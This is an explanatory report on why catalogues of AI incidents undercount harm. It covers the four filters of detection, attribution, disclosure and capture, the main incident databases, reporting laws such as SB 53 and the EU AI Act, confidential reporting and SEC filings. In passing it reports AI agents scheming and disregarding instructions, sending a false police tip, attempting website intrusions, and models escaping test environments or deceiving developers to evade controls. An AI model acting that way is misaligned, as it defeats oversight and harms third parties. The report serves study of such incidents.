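# Recorded and unrecorded harms from autonomous software: judging risk from an incomplete incident history

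## How a harm gets into the record, or fails to

Autonomous software chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. It runs self-driving cars and some medical devices. A computer worm, which copies itself from machine to machine, is an old and simple example. The newest is the AI agent, a program built on a language model that browses websites, writes code or sends messages to finish a task. An incident is an event in which such software caused or contributed to harm. Since 2018 several groups have kept public catalogues of incidents. One of the largest, the AI Incident Database, is modelled on aviation's shared accident records. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reports that those records get much of the credit for decades of improving safety.

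By September 2026, the numbering in the AI Incident Database had reached 1697. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged three catalogues and counted 9,001 separate incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. A reader may go through thousands of such entries and find no catastrophe, meaning an event that kills thousands of people or does damage on that scale. The danger may be modest, but the entries alone don't establish that, because they include only the harms that somebody noticed, understood, made public and filed, which are not a random sample of the harms that occurred. The central question is whether the missing harms make the risk greater than the recorded precedents suggest.

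Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as an entry. The AI Incident Database accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system, so it includes events that could have caused harm but did not. The software need not have acted on its own. Incident 1697, for example, concerns a former police officer in California who reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an automated monitor of news reports that showed about 18,935 "incidents & hazards" in November 2026. Allmendinger and colleagues screened that monitor's reports for harm that had actually happened, merged the duplicates, and kept 6,129 up to September. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* grades the entries of the AI Incident Database on five levels in each of 13 categories of harm. The top level for a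 single incident is "Catastrophic", but an entry with that grade need not be a catastrophe in the sense given above.

### Three kinds of unrecorded harm

A harm is recorded if it has an entry in a source that others can consult. It goes unrecorded when nobody detects it, when those who know of it keep it private, or when it is public but no catalogue includes it.

A single event can move from one of these conditions to the next. On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, was working through example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site and indicated that it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), the form ended up as spam and never reached the police, which makes this a near miss. AI Central's *Profitable Panic*, a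 commentary newsletter and so a weaker source, says Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and notified the police on 7 October. Public disclosure came on 9 October. For about ten weeks nobody knew what had happened, so a count of incidents made in August would have missed it. A count made on 1 October would also have missed it, because Anthropic had not yet made it public. The time between an event and its becoming public is the disclosure delay, which here was about twelve weeks.

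When a harm is known but private, whoever holds the evidence could fill the gap in the public record. Public databases contain only what people have reported publicly or submitted voluntarily, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out, while developers and deployers (the organisations that put a system to use) can collect comprehensive data on their own systems. A law can compel them to disclose the harms that somebody has detected, though not necessarily to the public. Allmendinger and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to market surveillance authorities, but not to the public.

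Harms that are public but uncatalogued can be found by searching patiently. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) reports a search of the social network X for cases of scheming, which it defines as an AI system's covert pursuit of goals that differ from those of its developers or users, and for related behaviour such as plain disregard of instructions. The search found 698 incidents in more than 183,420 transcripts that users had posted between October 2025 and March 2026. Many had real consequences, such as lost files, but none was catastrophic. The paper argues that catalogues based on news stories are likely to miss such cases, because journalists favour novel, emotive and fatal events, and a coding agent deleting a folder is usually none of these. One weakness of the method is that much of the evidence consists of screenshots, which are easier to fake than a chatbot's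 own share links. A fake that spreads becomes a legend, meaning a widely repeated story of an incident that did not happen, or did not happen as told.

### What a count of entries consists of

Exposure is the amount of use in which harm could occur, such as miles driven, conversations held or agent runs. The harm rate is the number of harms per unit of exposure. Multiplying the two gives the number of harms one should expect, recorded or not. The inclusion probability is the chance that a harm which occurred appears in a given record, and it converts harms into entries:

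**expected entries = exposure × harm rate × inclusion probability**

"Expected" is meant statistically, as an average around which the actual count will vary. Legends and duplicates would add to that count. A catalogue shows only the left-hand side of this relation, so a doubling of entries may come from any of the three factors on the right. The figures in this table are invented.

| What changes | Agent runs | Harms per 1,000 runs | Inclusion probability | Harms | Entries |
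|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1% | 1,000 | 10 |
| Use doubles | 2,000,000 | 1 | 1% | 2,000 | 20 |
| Harm rate doubles | 1,000,000 | 2 | 1% | 2,000 | 20 |
| Reporting doubles | 1,000,000 | 1 | 2% | 1,000 | 20 |
| Harm rate doubles, reporting halves | 1,000,000 | 2 | 0.5% | 2,000 | 10 |

Three of these rows end in 20 entries, but the software has become more dangerous per run in only one of them. In the row where reporting doubled, nobody suffered additional harm. The last row is more worrying because the harms have doubled and the catalogue hasn't changed.

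In practice, the probability that an incident is recorded changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, describes two opposing pressures on the AI Incident Database. People report more incidents when AI attracts public attention, and because attention tends to rise with use, the incident count can seem to follow use for reasons unrelated to harm. But as AI becomes routine, a given failure attracts less coverage. The proposal includes a guess, not backed by measurement, that the growing under-reporting heavily outweighs the effect of attention.

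The study of posts on X allows a rough attempt to separate the factors. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold from the first month to the last, while posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold. If the volume of discussion were a fair gauge of how readily people report, exposure and harm rate together would have risen by a factor of about 2.9 (4.9 divided by 1.7). That assumption is very uncertain. Incidents themselves prompt discussion, so dividing by 1.7 may correct too much, but it may correct too little if users have learned what is worth a screenshot. The two figures also don't separate an increase in the number of agents at work from worse behaviour per agent.

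A real catalogue also mixes many kinds of harm, each with its own exposure, harm rate and inclusion probability, and its total is the sum over all of them. If every kind had the same inclusion probability, the record would be incomplete but would show the kinds of harm in their true proportions. Because the probabilities differ, the record distorts those proportions, which is called selection bias.

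### The four filters

A harm's inclusion probability depends on four successive steps. Someone has to detect the harm, attribute it to the software, and disclose it, and the database then has to capture it.

Someone has to notice a harm before it can be recorded. A collision is easy to notice because it leaves wreckage, but a harm that builds up gradually may never be noticed. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of lost human creativity and critical thinking, which could be measured only over months or years. Detection also depends on who is looking and how hard. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* observes that companies that invest more in detection find more violations, so a careful firm can have a worse record than a careless one.

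Before a harm can be recorded as caused by autonomous software, someone has to attribute it to the software. In September 2026 the AI evaluator Transluce reported that agents had made crude and apparently failed attempts to hack into the website of Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June. According to the Associated Press, the activity resembled what Transluce had recently traced to OpenAI's agents, but the researchers could not confidently link these attempts to the company, and the Canadian government spoke only of "suspected" agent activity. Harms with several causes are even harder to attribute. Wikidata, the database behind much of Wikipedia, had a partial outage in May. Its operator, Wikimedia, believes that requests from OpenAI's agents may have contributed, AI Central reports. The outage was easy to detect, but whether it belongs in a catalogue of software harms depends on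 whether those requests did contribute.

**Disclosure.** A harm enters the record only if someone who knows about it discloses it. The companies involved seldom do. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had themselves reported fewer than 2 percent of incidents. Companies also seldom respond officially once an incident is public. The AI Incident Database began tagging official responses from developers and deployers in 2023, and Richards and colleagues found that only 5.8 percent of new incidents had one. Both figures cover only incidents that had already become public, mostly through the press, and leave out harms that companies successfully kept to themselves, so neither measures how likely a company is to disclose a harm it knows about. Users also have reasons to withhold information. Li and colleagues mention unsanctioned use of generative AI at work and in universities, which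 may be common and which the people involved have good reason to hide.

Companies seem to disclose some kinds of harm more readily than others. Allmendinger and colleagues compared incidents with the risk warnings that companies listed in the United States must file for investors. The filings covered the type of risk behind 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 2 percent of what the study calls social system harms, meaning damage to public information, democratic processes or the distribution of power. Two incidents from November 2024 involving Google's parent company, Alphabet, illustrate the difference. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk Alphabet had warned about in its filings. Changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish media outlets by 60 to 80 percent, and Alphabet's filings before and after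 contained no matching warning. Because these warnings describe types of risk rather than actual events, they are at best indirect evidence about disclosure of incidents, but they do suggest where companies feel pressure to disclose.

A publicly reported harm enters a catalogue only if it is found and judged to meet the catalogue's definition of an incident. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from the AIAAIC repository (a catalogue of AI, algorithmic and automation controversies) and 47 from the AI Incident Database. These numbers do not measure each catalogue's completeness, because the researchers removed duplicates and the three sources define an incident differently. They do show that a researcher who consulted only one source would have come away with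 a very different picture depending on which one it was.

What gets recorded depends on who submits reports as well as on the rules for inclusion. A handful of contributors have each sent the AI Incident Database hundreds of reports, while most have sent one, so what those few people read shapes what the database holds. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the database added 148 incident numbers between May and July 2026, a figure that depends on how fast the editors work as well as on how often things go wrong. The database also defines an incident as a single event, which excludes harms that accumulate. The AIAAIC repository's definition is narrower, specifying that the event be "sudden".

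The same features tend to help or hinder a harm at every filter, so differences in the chance of being recorded grow large. An acute, dramatic injury to an identifiable person, in an English-speaking country and a regulated industry, passes easily because there are witnesses, an investigator looks for the cause, the law may require a report, and the newspapers that catalogues rely on will print the story. By contrast, a program that screens benefit claims in a small country might wrongly turn away a few more applicants each month than a clerk would. Each applicant would see only their own refusal and couldn't compare it with the others, and the agency would have little reason to publish the comparison even if it made one.

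Selective reporting affects what we can learn from recorded incidents. Li and colleagues coded 499 publicly reported incidents of generative AI and found malicious use in 198 of them, much of it involving deepfakes, which are synthetic images, video or audio of real people. They warn that people may over-report deepfake impersonation because it is sensational and easy to understand. The count of 198 therefore reflects both how often people misuse these systems and how readily the press covers that misuse, in unknown proportions.

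### A worked example

Every number in this example is invented. The two harms are an agent sending someone's medical details to the wrong recipient and a self-driving car killing a pedestrian. Each chance below applies only to the harms that got past the previous filter, so the four chances multiply.

| Filter | Private harm: chance of passing | Left of 100 | Fatal crash: chance of passing | Left of 100 |
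|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.5 | 50 | 0.99 | 99 |
| Attribution | 0.5 | 25 | 0.95 | 94 |
| Disclosure | 0.2 | 5 | 0.95 | 89 |
| Capture | 0.2 | 1 | 0.95 | 85 |

The inclusion probability is 0.01 for the private harm and about 0.85 for the crash. Of the 99 in 100 private harms that go unrecorded, nobody notices 50. In another 25, the victim learns of the leak but doesn't suspect an agent, so these also go undetected as harms from software. Another 20 are known but kept private, and 4 are public but not catalogued. No single filter looks very strict, and half of these leaks are noticed, but few are recorded because a leak has to pass all four filters.

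Even if editors captured every public case, the private harm's chance of being recorded would rise only from 1 in 100 to 5 in 100. A disclosure duty that everyone obeyed would have the same effect if editing stayed the same. Both together would raise the chance to 25 in 100, and recording the other 75 would require better detection and attribution. Errors in the assumed probabilities also affect the estimates unequally. If the private harm's true chance of disclosure were 0.1 instead of 0.2, 100 entries would represent 20,000 harms instead of 10,000. Lowering the crash's chance of capture from 0.95 to 0.9 would raise the estimated number of crashes per 100 entries only from about 118 to about 124.

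Suppose 10,000 misdirected medical files and 100 fatal crashes occur in a year. The catalogue gains about 100 entries for the files and 85 for the crashes, so a reader would think the two problems are roughly equal, even though misdirected files are a hundred times as common. The record misses about 9,900 misdirected files and 15 fatal crashes. Which omission matters more depends on severity (how much harm one event does), which a count of entries leaves out.

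## Choosing a source of incident data

Counting fatal crashes requires a different source from counting misdirected medical files, because different people report the two harms, to different bodies and for different reasons. Most sources are of four kinds. Press-based catalogues collect news stories about harm. Mandatory reports are those companies must send to a regulator. Confidential schemes let people who saw something go wrong describe it to a body that has promised to protect them. Company filings are where companies warn investors about risks to their money.

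| Kind of source | Who reports | What counts | What the public sees | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press-based catalogue | Journalists first, then the volunteers or software that collect their stories | Harm, and often near harm, that someone has alleged in public | Each entry and the stories behind it | Examples, the range of harms that have occurred, a minimum number |
| Mandatory report | The company that built or runs the system | Events above a legal threshold | Anything from individual reports to nothing at all | Rates, if companies comply and someone knows the exposure |
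| Confidential report | Pilots, controllers, engineers and others close to the event | Whatever the reporter thought unsafe | Reports without names | How things go wrong, near misses included; a minimum number |
| Company filing | Executives and their lawyers | Risks and events that would matter to a reasonable investor | The whole filing | What a company has admitted, and which risks it expects to cost it money |

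Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, rank the evidence for an estimate of harm in four tiers. The first is direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as vehicle crash filings or drug-safety registers. The second is an estimate pieced together from partial sources, and the third is expert judgment. The fourth is to give no estimate, which they recommend when the plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude. They use press-based catalogues mainly as a lower bound, since the true number of harms can't be lower than the number on record. This holds only once someone has removed duplicates and false stories, and the amount of this checking varies a good deal between catalogues.

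### Press-based catalogues

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed existing databases in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*. The paper names only three that try to capture public information about AI harms: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and the AIAAIC repository.

The AI Incident Database depends on volunteers. According to Mengesha and colleagues, it had received 5,866 submissions by about May 2026, of which 4,932 (84 percent) came from 123 named people and 934 from an unknown number of anonymous contributors. Submissions are usually news articles, but some are court filings, academic papers or social media posts. Most contributors send in articles about incidents they happen to read about. Some set up keyword alerts or use machine translation to search in other languages.

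An editor then decides what the article is evidence of. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) distinguish a report, which is a source document, from an incident ID, which is the database's own short account of one event and may draw on many reports. Before creating an ID, the editor must find a specific event, an identifiable AI system, harm or credible near harm, and at least one source that supports the essentials. The system must also have played a causal part, which editors test by asking whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. Editors write "reportedly" or "allegedly" into the title and leave the reader to judge the sources, rather than investigating whether the allegation is true.

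Under the rule on near harm, an event qualifies if something outside the system prevented the damage. A robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts itself down usually doesn't, because the safeguard was built in. Editors also presume against including errors that stay inside a test and demonstrations of a security hole that nobody has exploited. These exclusions keep the catalogue manageable, but they omit events that matter to anyone studying how close agents come to serious damage. For example, if a developer's built-in checks stop an agent just before it deletes a customer's records, the database will probably have no entry.

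Suppose a driverless taxi blocks an ambulance, a local paper reports it, and eight months later a regulator opens an investigation. The AI Incident Database adds the regulator's notice to the existing incident as another report, and would do the same with a lawsuit, recall or apology. The OECD's monitor would probably list the notice as a new event.

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor turns news articles into incident records. The news service Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them by event. The monitor takes the events tagged with AI concepts, about 1,000 a day. A small language model filters out those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents (harm occurred), hazards (harm plausibly could have occurred) and unrelated events. The models then classify each article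 separately, and the event takes the label that most of its articles received, so an "incident" with two hazard stories out of three becomes a hazard. Finally, the software finds the ten existing summaries most similar to the new one, and another model checks whether any of them belongs with it. New articles can join an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to become separate events.

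A four-day window suits a story that fades within a week, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that articles about a single incident often appear months or even years later, as the first reports give way to analysis and trend pieces. The monitor therefore tends to split one incident into several. It also includes what they call composite narratives, which are stories about a pattern rather than a single event.

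One search shows how much the count of a harm depends on the catalogue and on how its entries are cleaned. It covered cases in the United States in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. The OECD's monitor yielded 8 full matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but only one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025 remained after composite narratives and duplicates were removed. The AI Incident Database yielded 2 matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025, and half of those 12 were safety tests or composite narratives. Two of the composites described such widespread harm that the language model scoring the entries put the total for 2025 between 10,014 and 110,025. The counts of one and three are the best figures for documented individual cases, but they are much too small to show a trend.

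People select and edit the entries in the AIAAIC repository by hand, as they do at the AI Incident Database. AIAAIC's full title also includes "controversies", which need not be single events, so the repository may include a dispute that develops slowly, even though AIAAIC uses the word "incident" only for something sudden. After removing duplicates, Allmendinger and colleagues found 2,872 incidents across the two catalogues.

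#### Totals and entry numbers

The AI Incident Database held over 750 incidents when Paeth, Atherton and colleagues reviewed it in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). It held 1,140 when Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* appeared in 2025, and 1,460 when Mengesha and colleagues counted. The highest incident ID in September 2026 was 1697, but this is not comparable with the earlier totals. When editors discover that two IDs describe the same event, they retire one and redirect it to the other. The highest ID therefore exceeds the number of incidents by however many IDs editors have retired or never published.

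Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD's monitor (14,530 in total). By November 2026 the total was about 18,935. It had grown by more than 700 a month over roughly half a year, compared with about 330 incident reports a month in 2025, according to the Anti-Corruption Report. This difference is not enough to conclude that harms doubled, because the 2025 figure may leave out hazards. The OECD also replaced its classification method in November 2024 and has been applying the new one to earlier material, which can change the total even when no new incidents or hazards occur. Its description of the monitor gives a rate of around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another.

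The raw OECD total is far too high to use as a count of harms, since Allmendinger and colleagues kept only 6,129 of the monitor's events after screening. The monitor is better suited to studying media attention. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* uses it that way, sorting the reports into 14 themes and tracking how each theme's share of coverage changes.

#### Cases that don't fit the form

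Some harms don't divide naturally into separate incidents. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which brought down the government, the authorities wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues use the case to show how hard it can be to date an incident or decide how many there were. It is unclear when the faulty component entered the process, or when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care. An editor could reasonably record one incident for the whole affair or one for every family. The database has a single entry for it, number 101.

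Repeated failures raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. A car model may brake for no reason on many motorways, and a translation program may make the same offensive mistake for thousands of users. One entry in the database covers a federal investigation into Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents, while other entries cover one collision each. Public reports often lack the technical detail an editor would need to separate the accidents. The database partly addresses this by recording variants, which are distinct events that involve the same system, similar causes and similar harms as a known incident. Editors still have discretion, and Atherton and McGregor allow a full new incident where a variant would hide a different place, victim or official response. A disinformation campaign and one notable fake within it can also have separate entries.

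Some harms cannot be identified in any one person. YouTube reportedly recommended more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result of the 2020 US presidential election. The database includes this as incident 348, though Paeth and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether any individual viewer was harmed. They also think that some facts cannot be recovered, because a developer may not have kept adequate logs or someone may have destroyed them. Even a law requiring every company to report would therefore leave gaps.

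A researcher should therefore read the entries and count the harms inside them. Two editorial practices can also produce a false trend, especially for agents. The first is tagging. In October 2026 the database expanded its vocabulary for tagging systems, including agents, but Atherton and McGregor do not require editors to research old entries again just to add such tags. A search by tag may therefore show a surge in agent incidents that is partly due to when the tags were added. The second is dating. Editors use the day of the harmful event if they know it. Otherwise they use the date of a lawsuit, then of the first report, and finally of the article's publication. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with company filings. They could establish when the harm began for only 1,036, and used the date in the database for the other 865.

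### Reports that the law requires

Where the law requires incident reporting, the company that holds the evidence must file a report even if no journalist noticed the incident. How useful the reports are to outsiders depends on the reporting threshold and on how much the regulator publishes.

| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| US crash-reporting order, third amendment | Crashes of automated vehicles that cause injury or more than $1,000 of property damage; for driver assistance, only more serious crashes | Five days for serious crashes; monthly for lesser crashes of automated vehicles | Individual crash reports, some with parts blacked out |
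| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" at developers of the most powerful models | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | A yearly anonymised summary, from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same kinds of event | 72 hours | No duty to publish the reports |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread breaches or critical infrastructure | No duty to publish the reports |
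| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents involving general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | "Without undue delay" | No duty to publish the reports |

The Standing General Order on crash reporting gives outsiders the most information. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, first issued it in 2021, and its third amendment took effect in June 2025. Its reporting rules are stricter for fully automated driving than for driver assistance, where a human remains responsible for watching the road. A driver-assistance crash must be reported if it kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag, or involves a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user.

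In both cases the system need only have been in use at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash. A company can't avoid reporting a crash on the grounds that the software handed control back to the driver a moment before impact, and nobody has to prove that the software was at fault. The reports therefore include many crashes that another driver caused.

Crash counts reported under NHTSA's order are not always comparable across manufacturers. NHTSA cautions that manufacturers whose cars transmit data after a crash can learn of and report crashes that makers of less connected cars may never hear about. Companies do not have to report miles driven, so calculating a crash rate requires mileage data from another source. The order's third amendment also changed the reporting threshold by dropping driver-assistance crashes that were reportable only because a vehicle needed towing, and by introducing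 the $1,000 minimum for minor crashes of automated vehicles. Either change could reduce the number of reports after June 2025 even if the roads were no safer.

In the United States, medical software falls under older rules for medical devices. A manufacturer that learns its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury has 30 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which publishes these reports in a database called MAUDE. The FDA advises against using the reports alone to calculate rates or compare devices, because many events go unreported and a report does not establish that the device caused the harm.

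#### The laws for frontier developers

The American state laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models, are much narrower. Under California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, companies report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must also accept reports from the public. The law lists four kinds of incident. The first is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single event. The second and third are unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control of a model, but these count only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

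An agent that breaks into another company's servers but injures nobody might therefore not have to be reported, unless it also deceived its developer in the way the law describes. The false murder tip in Philadelphia, which also injured nobody, might not have to be reported either. According to Mengesha and colleagues, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, apply to a handful of developers and leave most AI systems outside any reporting scheme. Besides the EU, they found no other jurisdiction that required reports specifically about AI as of May 2026. That list is growing, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) counts Illinois among the states with a framework inspired by SB 53.

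Under the EU's AI Act, an incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This is a lower bar than California's, since a single death or a case of unlawful discrimination is enough. The reporting duty in Article 55 has applied to providers of the largest general-purpose models since August 2025. The Act requires them to report "without undue delay", and the EU's voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but it should yield little data for some time. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The National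 Law Review reported both dates that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

Reports under the two articles will also go to different bodies, with national authorities receiving those about high-risk systems and the EU's AI Office receiving those about general-purpose models. Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has a mandate to combine the reports or share them with the public. The law may therefore add little to the public record available to outside researchers, even if regulators learn a great deal.

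California's government wants to widen its law, SB 53. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes recommendations, published on 18 November, that would expand incident reporting, have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, and give it authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The announcement refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. SB 53's injury requirement could exclude these incidents. The legislature has yet to act on the recommendations.

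If more incidents were reported, someone would have to sort the reports. Singer and colleagues treat the triage of incident information as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. A threshold as high as SB 53's should keep the number of reports small. A lower one would catch more warnings, but they would be hard to find among reports of trivial events unless the state hired people to read them all.

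Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) describes a campaign by the Future Society, a non-profit, for a national incident database. A bill introduced in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define the terms and open a path to federal reporting. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026), by the founder of the AI Incident Database, discusses the bill and advises governments to start with security incidents. McGregor argues that governments have long experience of coordinating data on software vulnerabilities, and that companies resist this less than a list of harms that lawyers could use against them. Starting with security may be good politics, but it would also build a selection bias into the official record, which would include break-ins years before it included wrong diagnoses or unfair refusals of credit.

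### Confidential reports

Aviation has a way to learn about events that no reporting threshold would cover. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976 for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send NASA accounts of mistakes they make or see. NASA removes identifying details and publishes a selection of the accounts in a searchable database.

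The reporter gets limited protection in return. The FAA does not use the reports to punish people. If it learns of a violation another way, it can still make a formal finding, but it will waive the fine or licence suspension if the person filed a report within ten days, the violation was inadvertent, and the person had not broken the rules in the previous five years. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. It also helps that pilots report to NASA, which has no power to discipline them.

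A pilot who drifts off the assigned altitude with no other aircraft nearby may be the only person who noticed, and would sensibly keep quiet without protection for reporting it. Protection gives the pilot a reason to explain what happened, including fatigue, a confusing display or a misheard instruction. A crash investigator has to reconstruct such details from wreckage and recordings, if they can be recovered.

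Voluntary reporting also makes the counts unsuitable for calculating rates. People differ in how much they know about the scheme and how much they fear the FAA, and pilots have more reason than most to report because they have licences to protect. NASA does not verify the reports. It warns users that the number of reports on a topic is only a minimum count of such events and cannot be used to estimate how common the problem is.

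A better reporting scheme will also raise the number of reports. In an invented example, pilots make 1,000 altitude errors in a year and report 5 percent of them, so NASA receives 50 reports. The next year, better training cuts the errors to 800, and the airlines convince crews that they really are protected when they report, so crews report 20 percent of their errors. NASA now receives 160 reports, more than three times as many, although errors have fallen by a fifth. If a manager took the increase as a sign of failure and disciplined the crews, reports could fall back to 50 within a year. The manager would then know less about the errors, and the system would be no safer.

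AI has only the beginnings of a confidential scheme for reporting incidents. In April 2025 MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, opened a site where companies can confidentially report attacks on their models and other malicious acts, according to the Anti-Corruption Report. The site mainly covers what outsiders do to or with AI, which a company can describe without admitting a fault of its own.

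McGregor attributes the wider reluctance to liability. A frank internal account of how a product hurt someone would help a plaintiff's lawyer, and a court can order the company to hand it over. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar cases pending. Many companies do collect what he calls "incident analogues", such as complaints and bug reports, without labeling them as harms. He recommends that company lawyers help turn lessons from these records into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. This might well make products safer, but the lessons would stay inside the company, so a competitor could repeat the same mistakes.

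He also calls for the blameless culture that he credits for aviation's success. NASA's scheme protects individuals from the regulator, but it gives airlines no immunity from passengers' lawsuits. Copying it for AI would help engineers who fear for their careers, provided that employers as well as regulators honoured the protection, but it would do little for companies that fear being sued. Aviation also never relied on confidential reports alone, since public investigators examine accidents whether or not the airline agrees. CSET has proposed a similar mixture for AI, combining mandatory reports to an independent body with voluntary reports and reports from the public.

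### What companies tell their investors

Companies listed in the United States must already disclose their material risks to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), though this duty protects investors and not the people a product harms. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Since a false statement can lead to legal liability, a filing that describes an incident is good evidence that something happened.

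SEC filings very rarely describe specific AI incidents. *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, a study by Chincholikar and Chawla in Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence, searched SEC filings for 307 incidents. The filings specifically described 4 of them, or 1.3 percent, and mentioned related legal consequences for 7.

Allmendinger and colleagues asked the more lenient question of whether the company had warned of the right type of risk. They took the 1,901 incidents in their merged catalogue that involved a listed company with filings both before and after the event. Language models sorted the incidents and warnings into the same 24 types, and people checked samples.

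| Was there a warning of that type? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after it | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before it | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

Even by this generous test, half of the incidents belonged to a type of risk that the company had left out both times. Companies themselves reported 1.7 percent of the incidents, close to the 1.3 percent in the smaller study. The two studies chose their incidents differently, so the low figure is unlikely to be a quirk of either method.

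Companies also rarely make specific changes to their warnings after an incident. Of the 845 cases with a suitable warning beforehand, companies left the text unchanged in 378 and made only unspecific revisions in 368. Meta, for example, added AI agents to its list of risks without acknowledging that the risk had already materialised.

The share of incidents with no matching warning in the filings fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026. Companies began warning about many types of risk at once after the release of ChatGPT, and a general warning takes little effort, so the drop may not reflect greater candour. Similarly, after the SEC issued guidance on cybersecurity in 2011, companies disclosed cybersecurity risks regardless of their exposure, and the link between their warnings and later breaches weakened.

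Differences between companies are just as hard to interpret. Tesla had warned in advance of the relevant type of risk for 93 percent of its incidents, Meta for 41 percent, and Amazon for about 5 percent (8 of 150). Tesla's incidents mostly involve driver assistance, an obvious danger to its business. A single warehouse injury may be too small to matter to a reasonable investor in a company of Amazon's size, however serious it is for the worker. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest this explanation, but they could observe only what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost.

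To make the filings timelier, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) propose in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* that the SEC add AI incidents to Form 8-K, which companies use to report important events between their regular filings. The proposal is modeled on a 2023 rule that gives companies four days to report a material cyberattack. If the new item kept the same materiality test, it would speed up the disclosure of costly incidents but leave out the many that hurt people without mattering to investors.

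It would also miss companies that do not file with the SEC. Of the 9,001 incidents in the merged catalogue, 6,771 involved no registered company. OpenAI, which was still private when Allmendinger and colleagues did their study, was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. So an investor who finds no incident in the filings still knows very little about whether one occurred.

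## Checking whether a reported incident happened

A reported incident may not have happened, because the AI Incident Database's editors don't investigate allegations and news outlets often repeat one another. One false entry barely changes a count of thousands, but claims about the first or worst event of its kind often depend on a single story.

Five checks will usually show how much weight a story can bear.

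1. **Find the earliest source.** Follow each citation back until the trail stops.
2. **Ask whether its author could have known.** Someone may be well placed to know that a plan existed and badly placed to know whether it worked.
3. **Look for an independent witness or a physical trace.** Ten articles about the same speech amount to one witness.
4. **Compare later versions with the earliest.** Watch for new numbers, places and deaths, and for the loss of words such as "reportedly" or "if".
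5. **Look for a correction** from the person who first told the story, the organisation involved, or the outlets that spread it.

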